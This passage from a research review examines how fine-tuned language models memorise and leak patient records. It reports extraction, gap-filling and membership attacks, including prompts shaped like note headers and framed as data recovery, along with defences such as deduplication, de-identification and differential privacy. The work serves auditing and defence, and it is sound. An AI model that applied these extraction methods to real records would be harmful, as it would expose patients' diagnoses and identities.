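The most striking result, the rise from 25 to 91, comes from one of five training runs that differed only in their random seed. The other four gave counts between 29 and 36. The count includes repeats, and in the run that produced 91, the number of distinct names was 15 both before and after fine-tuning. The model completed the same few names in more places, so this test gives little evidence that it had learned new ones.

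Fine-tuning can even reduce the number of personal details a model completes correctly. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's correct completions fell from 2,148 to 1,378 across all types of detail, mostly because correct postcodes fell from 775 to 30. The 775 included only 19 distinct postcodes, so the base model was probably guessing common local ones. The researchers had also replaced personal details in the desired answers with placeholders, and the fine-tuned model wrote such placeholders far more often than the base model. An attacker might avoid the placeholders with a better prompt.

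Szep and colleagues tried several such prompts, including one that presented the request as a data recovery task. They counted any name in the output that occurred anywhere in the dataset, and the fine-tuned model's total rose from 1,604 with the plain prefix to 46,186. They conclude that the plain test underestimates memorisation. However, the base model, which had never trained on the summaries, scored 45,637 with the same prompt, so most of these matches are probably common German names.

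The kind of task may also affect memorisation. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on summarisation and dialogue led to much more memorisation than fine-tuning on classification, reading comprehension or translation. Wang and Li point out that Zeng and colleagues' study used older and smaller models, such as BART, T5 and a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. Slack and Al Moubayed's results on newer models fit the same pattern. Llama 3 70B completed 20.8% of the tested samples from question-answering datasets, 26.5% from summarisation and 29.7% from instruction following.

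Szep and colleagues found a different order of tasks for names in inputs, with document sorting producing the most extractions. This is weak evidence against Zeng and colleagues' results, because the three tasks used different datasets. The financial documents contained placeholder names such as "John Doe", and the model completed 3,402 names from these documents before fine-tuning and 3,601 after. A fair test of task type would be to train the same model on the same records for different tasks.

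### Repetition

Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that the more often a passage occurs in a pretrained model's training data, the more likely it is to be extractable. Wang and Li found the same for full fine-tuning. They replaced part of their dataset with copies while keeping its size constant. When each paper appeared 20 times, more than half of GPT-2 Small's outputs paraphrased a training paper. Over ten epochs, the model was trained on each paper 200 times, and it had only a twentieth as many distinct papers to learn from. LoRA models trained on the same copies still showed almost no plagiarism.

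Models fine-tuned with LoRA can still memorise repeated records. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data containing 16 copies of one case report, adapting only the output matrices at rank 1. Given the first half of the report, the model reproduced all 26 remaining tokens when the software nearly always picked the most likely token. With more random sampling, it matched only six tokens in a row.

Szep and colleagues found that repetition was a poor predictor for names. In one run of the 1-billion-parameter Llama, they compared how often each name occurred in the discharge summaries with how often the model produced it. The best straight line was

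extractions = 0.047 × occurrences + 1.124

so 100 more occurrences went with about five more extractions. The line explained 23.7% of the variance. Names in letterheads were among the most frequent in the dataset, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. They suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

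The older finding can still hold because it concerns repeated passages. A surname that occurs in 300 different letters follows many different prefixes, so no single prefix becomes a reliable cue for it. The extraction count also included any name from the dataset, even one from another letter, so it mixes memorised names with common ones. Removing duplicate notes is still sensible, but a hospital should not assume that a patient who appears only once is safe.

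### Models that fill gaps

The models discussed so far predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model starts with some or all of the text masked and fills it in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each gap. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* compared the two kinds of model on Enron emails and found that the diffusion models leaked fewer personal details. However, these tests supplied only the text before each secret, and a diffusion model can also use the text after it.

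Wang and Asokan argue that this underestimates the risk, because someone with a redacted document usually has the text on both sides of the gap. They fully fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron messages for five epochs. LLaDA recovered 2.0% of the email addresses in the hidden part of a 100-token passage when given the first 50 tokens, and 6.3% when given 25 tokens from each end. With 25 tokens from each end of messages that had not been in the fine-tuning data, it recovered 0.11%, so chance explains very little of the leak.

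The next test hid only the email address or phone number and supplied the surrounding text. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers, up from 1.4% and 0.3% before fine-tuning. Dream recovered 10.8% of the addresses and 35.8% of the phone numbers. This is close to a worst case because the attacker also learns how many tokens are missing, which a black bar or a "[NAME]" label would not reveal exactly.

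Left-to-right models are not safer against this attacker. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same emails, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. The researchers then sampled 16 candidates for each gap, added the text that followed, and kept the one that made the whole passage most probable. This raised recovery to about 50%, above LLaDA's best result. Publishing redacted records is therefore risky if the attacker can query a model of either type trained on the originals.

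Reconstructing a prompt from its response is easier with diffusion models than with ordinary ones. After supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and responses, LLaDA reconstructed 3.4% of the prompts exactly, and Dream 1.8%. Some short prompts may be easy to guess from their responses, but a patient's question could reveal more than the reply. Further training on other data did not reliably remove what the models had memorised. After Wang and Asokan trained the Enron version of LLaDA on general instructions, it recovered fewer email addresses than before but about as many phone numbers.

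### Model size and what small models can show

Under full fine-tuning, larger models generally memorise more. Slack and Al Moubayed extracted 12.2% of the tested samples from Pythia 2.8B and 21.8% from Pythia 12B. They extracted 18.0% from Llama 3 8B and 25.7% from Llama 3 70B, which is almost nine times as large but memorised less than one and a half times as much. These rates include any correct completions that the base model could have produced.

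Distinguishing memorisation from guessing matters more as models grow, because larger models guess better. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separates text that a model has memorised from text that it would probably produce anyway. Larger models reproduced more training text, but a smaller share of that text was memorised. For names and similar items of four tokens, up to 90% of apparent extractions failed the stricter test. This helps explain why the untuned Gemma 3 12B could complete 90 names from hospital letters, while the 1-billion-parameter version completed 16.

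Model size affects memorisation less when training continues until the model has learned every item. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all recalled 98% to 100% of the 1,000 facts they were taught, but correctly answered at most 18% of questions that required combining those facts with others. A direct question about a patient may therefore reveal a stored fact that an indirect one would not.

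Most of the evidence on private records comes from models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, and its direction is easier to generalise to larger models than its numbers. Full fine-tuning was clearly risky at every size that Slack and Al Moubayed tested. For LoRA, a reassuring result at 1 billion parameters is weak evidence about a much larger model, because Hou and colleagues' results jumped at 7 billion. By contrast, Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of extracted names in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The owner of a large model would need to audit that model, using its own base model as a control.

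Some experiments on commercial models have extracted text that the models learned before fine-tuning. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the novels of Haruki Murakami and then extracted passages from books by other authors. Across their experiments, fine-tuning raised the share of a book recoverable in runs of at least five words by 2.5 to more than 15 times. The models had already learned those passages, and fine-tuning made them easier to extract. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) draws the same distinction for *New York Times* articles recovered from a fine-tuned ChatGPT. These results show that very large models hold long passages of text, but they do not measure how much such a model would retain from a few thousand patient notes.

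## What models trained on patient records reveal

The first well-known attempt to extract patients' details from a model trained on hospital notes mostly failed. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. Researchers had already released versions trained on de-identified notes, but it was unclear whether a hospital could safely release one trained on notes that still contained names. To test this, the team inserted invented names into MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records with the names removed. They then tried to recover the names and each patient's conditions from the trained model, for example by having it fill a gap in a sentence about a named patient. Their attacks identified conditions no better than guessing the most common ones for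 every patient. The researchers warned that stronger attacks, or attacks on models built to generate text, might succeed.

BERT is a poor target for extracting records because it doesn't write documents. Developers who fine-tune it for a task usually replace the layer that predicts words with one that outputs labels, such as "medication" or "person". *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* points out that nobody can then prompt the model to continue a text. A generative model learns to predict every next token of a note and can output hundreds in a row, so anyone who has the opening of a record can prompt it for the rest.

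Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, used membership inference attacks to compare BERT-type models with left-to-right models such as GPT-2. They measured leakage of up to 7%. BERT-type models leaked less than left-to-right ones, and small models leaked less than large ones. Hospitals now mostly fine-tune left-to-right models far larger than GPT-2, so both differences suggest more leakage today than in 2021.

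### Ten thousand emergency admissions

The part of Li and colleagues' study that used records from the Yale New Haven Health System comes closest to an audit of an ordinary hospital project. It took one record from each of 13,000 patients admitted through an emergency department between 2014 and 2024, and used 10,000 of the records for training. The researchers fine-tuned two models of 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 Instruct and the medical model Med-Llama-3, to list a patient's diagnoses from the doctor's account of the present illness, its date and the laboratory results. They used LoRA at rank 64 and kept the version with the lowest held-out loss. Fine-tuning made the models more useful. Llama 3's first diagnosis, for example, was correct for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%.

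The researchers then tested every training record for copied runs, using openings of different lengths as prompts. These are the shares of records for which a model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens:

| Prompt length | Llama 3: base → fine-tuned | Med-Llama-3: base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% → 2.29% | 0.00% → 4.63% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% → 3.89% | 0.06% → 7.53% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% → 17.26% | 1.03% → 22.27% |
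| 300 tokens | 4.17% → 23.82% | 5.18% → 25.88% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% → 28.17% | 8.82% → 30.52% |

For Llama 3, fine-tuning added about 2 percentage points with the shortest prompt and 21 with the longest. But an attacker who has 500 tokens of someone's record already knows a lot about that person.

The base models had never trained on these records, yet they matched 7% to 9% of them when the prompt was long. The most likely reason is that hospital records are repetitive and list laboratory results in a fixed format, so a longer prompt gives the model more to copy. The fine-tuned models could copy in the same way and had also learned the hospital's phrasing. Li and colleagues used their held-out records to choose a model version and measure accuracy, but did not report match rates for them. The 21 points therefore reflect only the first subtraction in the worked audit above, not the second,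 and some of them probably come from learning the hospital's phrasing.

To find out what the copied text disclosed, the researchers used software to search 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama 3 for protected health information (PHI). They checked every hit by hand against the patient's record and confirmed 3,192 items (2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations), or roughly one for every three records.

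This count is hard to interpret because the researchers report no matching figure for the base model, which could guess some ages and copy others from the prompt, since doctors often begin their account of an illness with the patient's age. The researchers also do not report how many of the 901 names belonged to patients. Their definition of PHI includes clinicians' names, and their printed example of a leaked name is a doctor's signature under a report. A model is likely to learn the name of a doctor who signs hundreds of reports, and reproducing it usually does patients little harm.

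Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs themselves and found another 128 items. Thirty were PHI that the software had missed, although 23 of these were just the patient's sex. The other 98 fell outside the standard definition. They included 32 mentions of who had supplied the medical history (such as a daughter), 29 laboratory findings, 19 references to alcohol, drug or tobacco use, and 7 medications. The researchers chose the 200 from outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original record, so the rate does not apply to all 10,000. But the review shows that a PHI count can miss what a patient would most want to keep private. An output that mentions a drinking problem but no name would add nothing to the count, even if the attacker's prompt already identified the patient.

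The researchers saved Med-Llama-3 after each epoch to see when the copying began. The share of records with a 30-token match had already risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch. Held-out loss kept falling until the seventh, when diagnostic accuracy also peaked and the match rate was 7.53%. By the tenth epoch, the match rate had reached 11.61% and the diagnoses had become less accurate. Stopping at the seventh epoch therefore gave more accurate diagnoses and less memorisation than continuing to the tenth, but most of the memorisation had already happened by then. Slack and Al Moubayed found the same pattern on public text.

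### Notes in continued pretraining

Li and colleagues measured far more copying from Me-LLaMA 13B, whose continued pretraining included clinical notes from MIMIC-III. With a prompt of only 50 tokens, the model had a 30-token match rate of 15.32% on those notes, compared with 0.10% for the baseline, Llama 2 7B. The baseline is smaller, but size can hardly explain such a large gap. Again, the study had no control set of unseen notes from the same hospital, so the 15% includes an unknown amount of standard phrasing. The public version of MIMIC-III also has no real patient names, so a passage copied from it would be much harder to connect with a person than one from the Yale records.

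Training a model further on something else may not remove what it has memorised. Li and colleagues tested this on Meditron 7B, whose developers had continued its pretraining on clinical guidelines. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on medical exam questions and compared which 50-token passages from the guidelines it reproduced before and after. With 500-token prompts, 87% of the passages that either version reproduced were common to both, so the fine-tuned version still reproduced about 93% of what the earlier one had. With 50-token prompts, the corresponding figure was 79%.

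These passages came from public guidelines, which may have appeared in several places in the model's training data, and LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does, so a model might forget patient notes faster. Even so, a hospital that continues pretraining a model on its notes and then trains it to answer questions has no reason to assume that the second step erases what the model memorised in the first.

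### From an appointment reminder to a diagnosis

All of these tests gave the model part of the record, which most people who might pry into a patient's history do not have. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested what such people could do with less. The researchers continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight 9-billion-parameter model, on 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices across the United States. The notes covered 26,948 patients and still contained names and dates. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive entries in their records: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion.

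The weakest attacker knew only a patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. A stronger one also had the patient's name, and a still stronger one had a partial list of medications as well, from which the researchers had removed any drug that would reveal the diagnosis. The next attacker had the patient's name, date of birth, date of the latest visit, provider and practice, which an appointment reminder might contain. The two strongest also had the beginning of the latest note, one through the reason for the visit and the other through the doctor's account of the illness. In each case, the researchers put this information in a prompt and had the model write a note of up to 1,000 tokens.

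When the attacker had only demographic details, an average of 4.8% of the generated note consisted of runs of at least 30 tokens from the patient's real notes. For the strongest attacker, the share was 85.6%. The largest increase came from adding the appointment details, after which the model copied at least one such run in 95.9% of its outputs. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes about the same patient, and 28.7% of the copied passages joined text from more than one note without a break. The details of one visit can therefore expose text about others. For example, if Ottoline Vashkevar's neighbour saw a reminder for her blood pressure check and prompted the model with its details, the generated note might include what she told the doctor about alcohol two years earlier.

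Copied text need not contain anything sensitive, so the researchers also had another language model, GPT-5, read each output and judge whether it attributed one of the six conditions to the patient. A human check of 300 outputs found that 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. A reviewer then went through all 1,084 positive verdicts on outputs that rested only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them. These are the AUCs after that correction, for patients whose notes were in the training data:

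| What the attacker has | Mean of six | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| + name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| + medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| + reason for visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| + account of illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

A model might also infer the right answer, for example by guessing from a patient's age and sex that an abortion is plausible, or by associating a certain clinic with HIV care. The researchers therefore ran the same prompts for patients whose notes they had kept out of training, matched on age, sex and number of notes. For the three weakest attackers, the mean AUC differed between the two groups by at most 0.024. With appointment details, the gap widened to 0.223 on average, and was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32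 for HIV. The AUC for patients outside training was thus about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV. This is strong evidence that the model disclosed most of these diagnoses because it had been trained on the patients' own notes.

The jump between the third and fourth attackers may come partly from the prompt's layout rather than from the dates and names. For the weaker attackers, the researchers listed the facts and added the words "patient note:". For the fourth, they put the appointment details in the same layout as the header of a real note, so the prompt matched the start of a training document. Needing the right layout would do little to protect patients, since an attacker could copy it from any note that uses the same template, including their own.

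The training procedure also favoured memorisation. Ronaghi and colleagues trained for three epochs and tested the final version, but held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch (0.409) and had risen to 0.447 by the third. Developers usually release the version with the lowest held-out loss, which here would probably have leaked less, though the Yale results suggest it would still have leaked some records. The tested model also lacked the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, which might have made it less likely to continue a note or more likely to comply with a request for one. De-identifying the notes before training would remove the names and dates this attack depends on, although software misses some of them. The researchers present their results as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how much a typical clinical model leaks.

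### How often a disclosed diagnosis would be correct

When prompted with appointment details, the model was right 98% of the time when it attributed an abortion to a patient, and every time when it attributed HIV. This share of correct positive attributions, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. The researchers built their test groups so that about half the patients had the condition, whereas in the full training data 7.79% of patients had a recorded abortion and 0.99% had HIV. Both rates are probably higher than in an ordinary practice, because the researchers selected patients with sensitive diagnoses.

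The scores also exclude every output that did not mention the condition or did not make clear whether the patient had it. For abortion, only 76 of 200 outputs were scored, and 84% of those concerned patients who had had an abortion. An AUC of 0.91 therefore does not mean that the attack works on 91% of patients.

The published figures are detailed enough to work out what happened in the whole group of 200. About 101 of these patients had had an abortion, and the model disclosed it for 58 of them, or 57%. It wrongly attributed an abortion to 1 of the other 99. If s is the share of patients with the condition for whom the model discloses it, f is the share of other patients to whom the model wrongly attributes it, and π is how common the condition is, then

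PPV = (s × π) / (s × π + f × (1 − π))

With a sensitivity of 57.4%, a false-positive rate of 1.0% and a prevalence of 7.79% in the training population, the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 83%. In a practice where 2% of patients had a recorded abortion, it would be about 54%. These values are rough because the false-positive rate is based on a single error. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.03% to 5.5%, which gives a PPV between 47% and 99% in the training population.

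The result for HIV is even less certain. The model disclosed it for 31 of about 91 patients who had it, and did not wrongly attribute it to any of the other 109. With no false positives, the formula gives a PPV of 100% however rare the disease is. But a single false positive would have cut the PPV to 27% at the prevalence in the training data, and the sample is too small to rule out a value as low as 9%.

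Even a PPV of 27% would be a serious leak. If the attack flagged a patient in this population as having HIV, the chance that they had it would rise from about 1 in 100 to more than 1 in 4. An employer or a violent partner might act on that. A patient wrongly flagged could suffer the same treatment and would have trouble proving the model wrong.

### Why clinical notes are easy to memorise and hard to audit

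Clinical notes contain a lot of text that wasn't written for the individual patient, because doctors start from templates and the software fills in headings and standard findings such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". In Ronaghi and colleagues' test with appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template text. In the section that reviews the body's systems one by one, the figure was about 87.5%. Among whole passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A match rate that counts all of this text as leakage greatly exaggerates the harm.

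Most of what the model copied from patients' medical histories and from accounts of their present illness was specific to one person. An auditor who reports one match rate for whole notes averages these sections with the standard findings, and could get the same figure for a harmless model and a dangerous one. Ronaghi and colleagues separated the template text from the revealing text with a list of section headings and a few search patterns. When they checked 100 passages of each kind by hand, the method had correctly classified all the template text and 94% of the revealing text.

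Doctors also copy text from a patient's previous note into the new one, a practice known as copy-forward. A sentence about an abortion in 2019 may therefore still appear, word for word, in a note from 2025. Each copy gives the model another chance to learn the sentence. Copying usually preserves the words around the sentence too, which makes this repetition more dangerous than the repetition of scattered surnames in Szep and colleagues' hospital letters.

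Of the passages the model copied that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% occurred in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copy-forward probably increases memorisation. This fits experiments on repeated text, but the figure alone does not establish it. If 37.5% of all revealing passages in the training data also recur across a patient's notes, the model is no more likely to memorise repeated passages than others. A direct test would be to remove the duplicates, retrain the model and compare how much it memorises.

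Long histories expose patients even when the notes contain no copied text. The family practices' patients had an average of 14 notes each, and one had 151. Over three epochs, the model trained on the average patient's notes 42 times, and nearly every note linked the same name and date of birth to the same chronic conditions. The Yale dataset had only one record per patient, which may be partly why the Yale models copied less of their training data. But the two studies also differed in training method, prompts and learning rates (Ronaghi and colleagues' peak rate was 20 times as high), so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from patient histories.

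Rare conditions are a further concern because a model has to memorise a disease that occurs in only one patient's notes, just as it does a rare surname. Ronaghi and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Abortion and HIV were much rarer in the training data than depression and anxiety, and the model disclosed them more accurately. But PTSD and bipolar disorder each occurred in 4.3% of patients, and their AUCs with appointment details were 0.68 and 0.78. Other differences between conditions, such as how plainly doctors record them, must also matter.

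### Patients whom the average conceals

Patients with unusual records may also be easier to identify as members of the training data. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, for example if a model was trained only on cancer patients (*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models*, 2026). *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking which details about a person make the attack succeed. A model fails this check if those details point to one individual, as a unique diagnosis would.

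The main evidence on individual patients is *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published by Knolle, Menten and colleagues in *Nature* in June 2026. They ran membership attacks on models trained on seven established medical datasets, including images, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and electronic health records. Earlier work had reported the average risk across all patients and judged common medical models largely safe, but this study calculated the risk for each patient. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) reported in *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) that the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to the models with nearly 100% certainty. The worked audit above had a similar result, with an AUC of 0.51 even though the model had memorised 34 notes.

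The attacks succeeded more often on larger models, and they worked especially well on patients from groups with few members in the dataset. Nature Asia lists people with rare diseases, members of racial minorities, people from less represented socioeconomic groups, and those of the less common sex. Some of the patients at greatest risk are therefore also those for whom medical models tend to make worse predictions. A hospital that left them out of the training data would protect their privacy but make those predictions even worse.

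According to TUM, an attacker in this study needs access to the model, the exact data point in question (perhaps from an earlier theft), and enough computing power to train comparable models on similar data. An ordinary person might have the first but not the other two. The study does not appear to have covered models that write text, since Physics World (2026) reports that Knolle plans to investigate generative models next. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about a fine-tuned Llama, but auditors could apply its patient-by-patient method to one.

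In a follow-up by the same group, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) identify a harm that requires no attacker. They tested what happens when patients return to a hospital whose diagnostic model was trained on their old records. For each of four datasets of electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and health records, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. About half the models had therefore trained on a given patient's past records, and the researchers compared these models' predictions on that patient's later records with those of the other models. This is the counterfactual test that Zhang and colleagues applied to documents, except that the record used for testing is not the one used for training.

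Training on a patient's old records changed the models' predictions for that patient's later records. The average effect was small, but for some later records the predicted probability of a condition shifted by more than 70 percentage points. Predictions tended to shift towards the patient's earlier state of health. If someone had contributed only normal electrocardiograms and then came back with a new condition, the models trained on those electrocardiograms were more likely to miss it. When a patient's health had not changed, the same models looked more accurate than they were. In the largest dataset, with electrocardiograms from 1.8 million people, the researchers still detected an effect more than 25 years after a patient's last training record.

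How often this happened depended heavily on the type of model. On emergency department records, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of later records. A small neural network did so for 0.12% and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for 0.04%. None of these is a language model, so the rates are not estimates for one. Knolle and colleagues propose that a patient's records resemble one another over the years, so a new record can act as a partial cue for an old one. This explanation could well apply to clinical notes. Similarly, when Ronaghi and colleagues' model was given the header of one visit, it reproduced text from several others.

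Hospitals could avoid the diagnostic errors by not using the model on patients whose data it was trained on, but they would need to know who those patients are. Knolle and colleagues point out that de-identification, which is meant to protect these patients, makes them hard to find.

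## Ways to limit memorisation and what they cost

An organisation can limit memorisation by editing its records before training, changing the training procedure, or working on the finished model. Editing the records is the simplest because the training software stays the same.

### Removing repeated text

Noor and colleagues measured how much repetition during fine-tuning affects memorisation. They planted email addresses and phone numbers, each with its preceding text, between 1 and 50 times among 75,000 ordinary examples. They then fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with LoRA and prompted them with the preceding text. Llama 3.2 1B completed 16% of the values planted five times, 64% of those planted ten times and 95% of those planted twenty times. Gemma 3 1B completed almost none of those planted ten times but 62% of those planted fifty times. One of the training tasks was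 to list personal details found in a text, which may have made these models more likely to output them.

Removing duplicate text from the training data should prevent many leaks. *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding that deleting repeated passages from pretraining data cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. But near-copies are harder to catch. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), a membership test on a sequence planted ten times had an AUC of 0.90. Changing four tokens in the copies lowered the AUC only to 0.87, yet such changes can hide the copies from software that deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens. Clinical notes copied forward with a new date or blood pressure create the same problem. Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication did not help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times, perhaps because some near-copies survived.

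Stricter deduplication rules remove more data. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) tests a version that drops records with repeated email addresses. A hospital that applied such a rule to patients' names would keep about one note per patient and lose the record of how each illness progressed.

### Removing names and other identifiers

De-identification software finds names, dates, addresses and similar details, and deletes or replaces them. A model cannot memorise a surname that is not in its training data, so this blocks attacks that start from a patient's name. The software misses some identifiers, and its published accuracy depends on which ones the test counted. *Morpheus* (2026) cites a test in which a locally run Llama 3 70B model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters, but the test counted only the patient's name, date of birth, patient number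 and address. In *Morpheus*'s own evaluation on Greek text, dates of care and institutional identifiers made up 254 of the 271 items missed. Language models can also damage the notes they clean. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that incorrect de-identification may change clinically relevant facts.

Even perfect removal of identifiers leaves clues about the patient. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict six facts from what remained: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. The model recovered the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time. For the borough, the AUC was 0.83 with the original notes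 and 0.78 with the de-identified ones, so de-identification removed little of the geographical information. The diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59.

The researchers next looked up the predicted facts in a patient database and picked someone at random from the matches. At the most successful setting, they had a 0.34% chance of naming the right patient, about 37 times the 0.0091% achieved by always guessing the most common values. This assumes that the attacker's database covers every patient. An insider might have such a database, but a stranger is unlikely to. But a random pick ignores everything else in the note, and a neighbour who recognised a hobby or an accident would do better. *DIRI* (2024) reports re-identifying 9% of patients in a database of several thousand after masking every identifier that existing tools had found. The smaller database makes the task easier, so the two rates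 are not comparable.

These attacks use the notes themselves, not a model trained on them. They matter for fine-tuning because a model that reproduces most of a de-identified note reveals the same clues. A model can also leak whether a record was in its training data. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) describes a successful membership inference attack on a classifier trained on de-identified notes.

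### Adjusting ordinary training

Some precautions have little downside. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate led to more memorisation even at the same training loss, and that models memorised more of each record when trained on fewer records. They recommend using the lowest learning rate that achieves the required performance and as much data as possible. Neither precaution was enough to stop memorisation in their experiments. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, barely reduced it. Goldfish loss, which leaves a pseudorandom selection of tokens out of the loss, also had little effect.

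Their own method, TRAP, targets text that only one record can explain. Developers split the records in half, train a reference model on one half, and then train the model they will release on the other. The loss for each token becomes

loss = −log p(token) + w × max(0, log p(token) − log p_ref(token))

where p is the probability from the model in training, p_ref is the reference model's, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Both models learn to predict "Blood pressure stable", so the penalty stays small. Only one half contains "Vashkevar", so the penalty begins as soon as the model gives the name more probability than the reference does. At w = 1, that token then stops pushing the weights at all.

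On student essays and clinical cases, TRAP removed most of the measured memorisation from a 1-billion-parameter model with little loss of performance. It offers no guarantee, and its evaluation did not include attackers who adapt to it. The released model also learns directly from only half the data, and much of the penalty would not apply to a patient with notes in both halves.

### Differential privacy and how DP-SGD works

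Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing Ottoline Vashkevar's note can therefore multiply the probability of training producing any given set of weights by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, often 1 in 100,000. Because the guarantee applies to the weights, it holds even against someone who has them, and it also covers paraphrases and any synthetic text sampled from the model.

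The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, a modified form of the training step. Ordinary software computes one average gradient for a batch of records. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient g for each record, which takes more computing, and shortens any gradient longer than a set length C:

g(clipped) = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

If C is 1 and the rare surname gives Vashkevar's note a gradient of length 12, the software divides that gradient by 12. It then adds up the clipped gradients of the B records in the batch, adds random noise and divides by B:

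update = (1/B) × [sum of clipped gradients + noise], with noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²) for each weight

One note can now shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Every step still reveals a little, so privacy accounting adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. Developers choose ε, δ and the number of epochs, and the software calculates the noise level σ they need. A smaller ε or a longer run needs more noise.

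Noor and colleagues found that clipping alone cut extraction from Llama 3.2 1B at twenty copies from 95% to 39%, but at fifty copies the model completed every value. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised extraction at fifty copies from 62% to 83%. With noise added at ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts across the four models succeeded, and drawing ten random samples per value also recovered none.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy (DP) reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 54% to 32% for VaultGemma, which did about as well as random guessing among the test's three answers. The private runs used the same learning rate and number of epochs as the ordinary ones, although DP often needs higher rates and longer training. Better settings would probably have recovered some accuracy,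 but might also have let the models memorise more. VaultGemma's developers had used DP in its pretraining, but this didn't protect the new records. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model completed 46% of the values that had occurred fifty times.

### What a given epsilon promises

For membership inference, the definition translates into a limit on the true-positive rate (TPR) at any false-positive rate (FPR):

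TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Suppose an attacker tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%. At ε = 1, e^ε is 2.718, so the attack can identify at most 2.7% of the training records, compared with 1% by guessing. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the limit is 2,981%, which doesn't restrict the attack at all. The limit falls below 100% only at false-positive rates under about 0.03%.

Extraction follows a similar rule, but the result depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a limit that implies

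chance of extraction ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

where κ is the chance of naming the secret in the same number of guesses without a model trained on it. If κ is 1 in 100 million for the surname "Vashkevar", then ε = 8 still limits a single guess to about 1 in 33,500, leaving δ aside. With 10,000 guesses, the limit rises to 30%. A diagnosis that an outsider could guess one time in ten gets no protection at ε = 8, and at ε = 1 the limit is 27%. A loose guarantee can thus protect a rare name while leaving a common diagnosis exposed. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, make the general point that DP limits how much training on a record helps an attacker, not the attacker's total chance of success.

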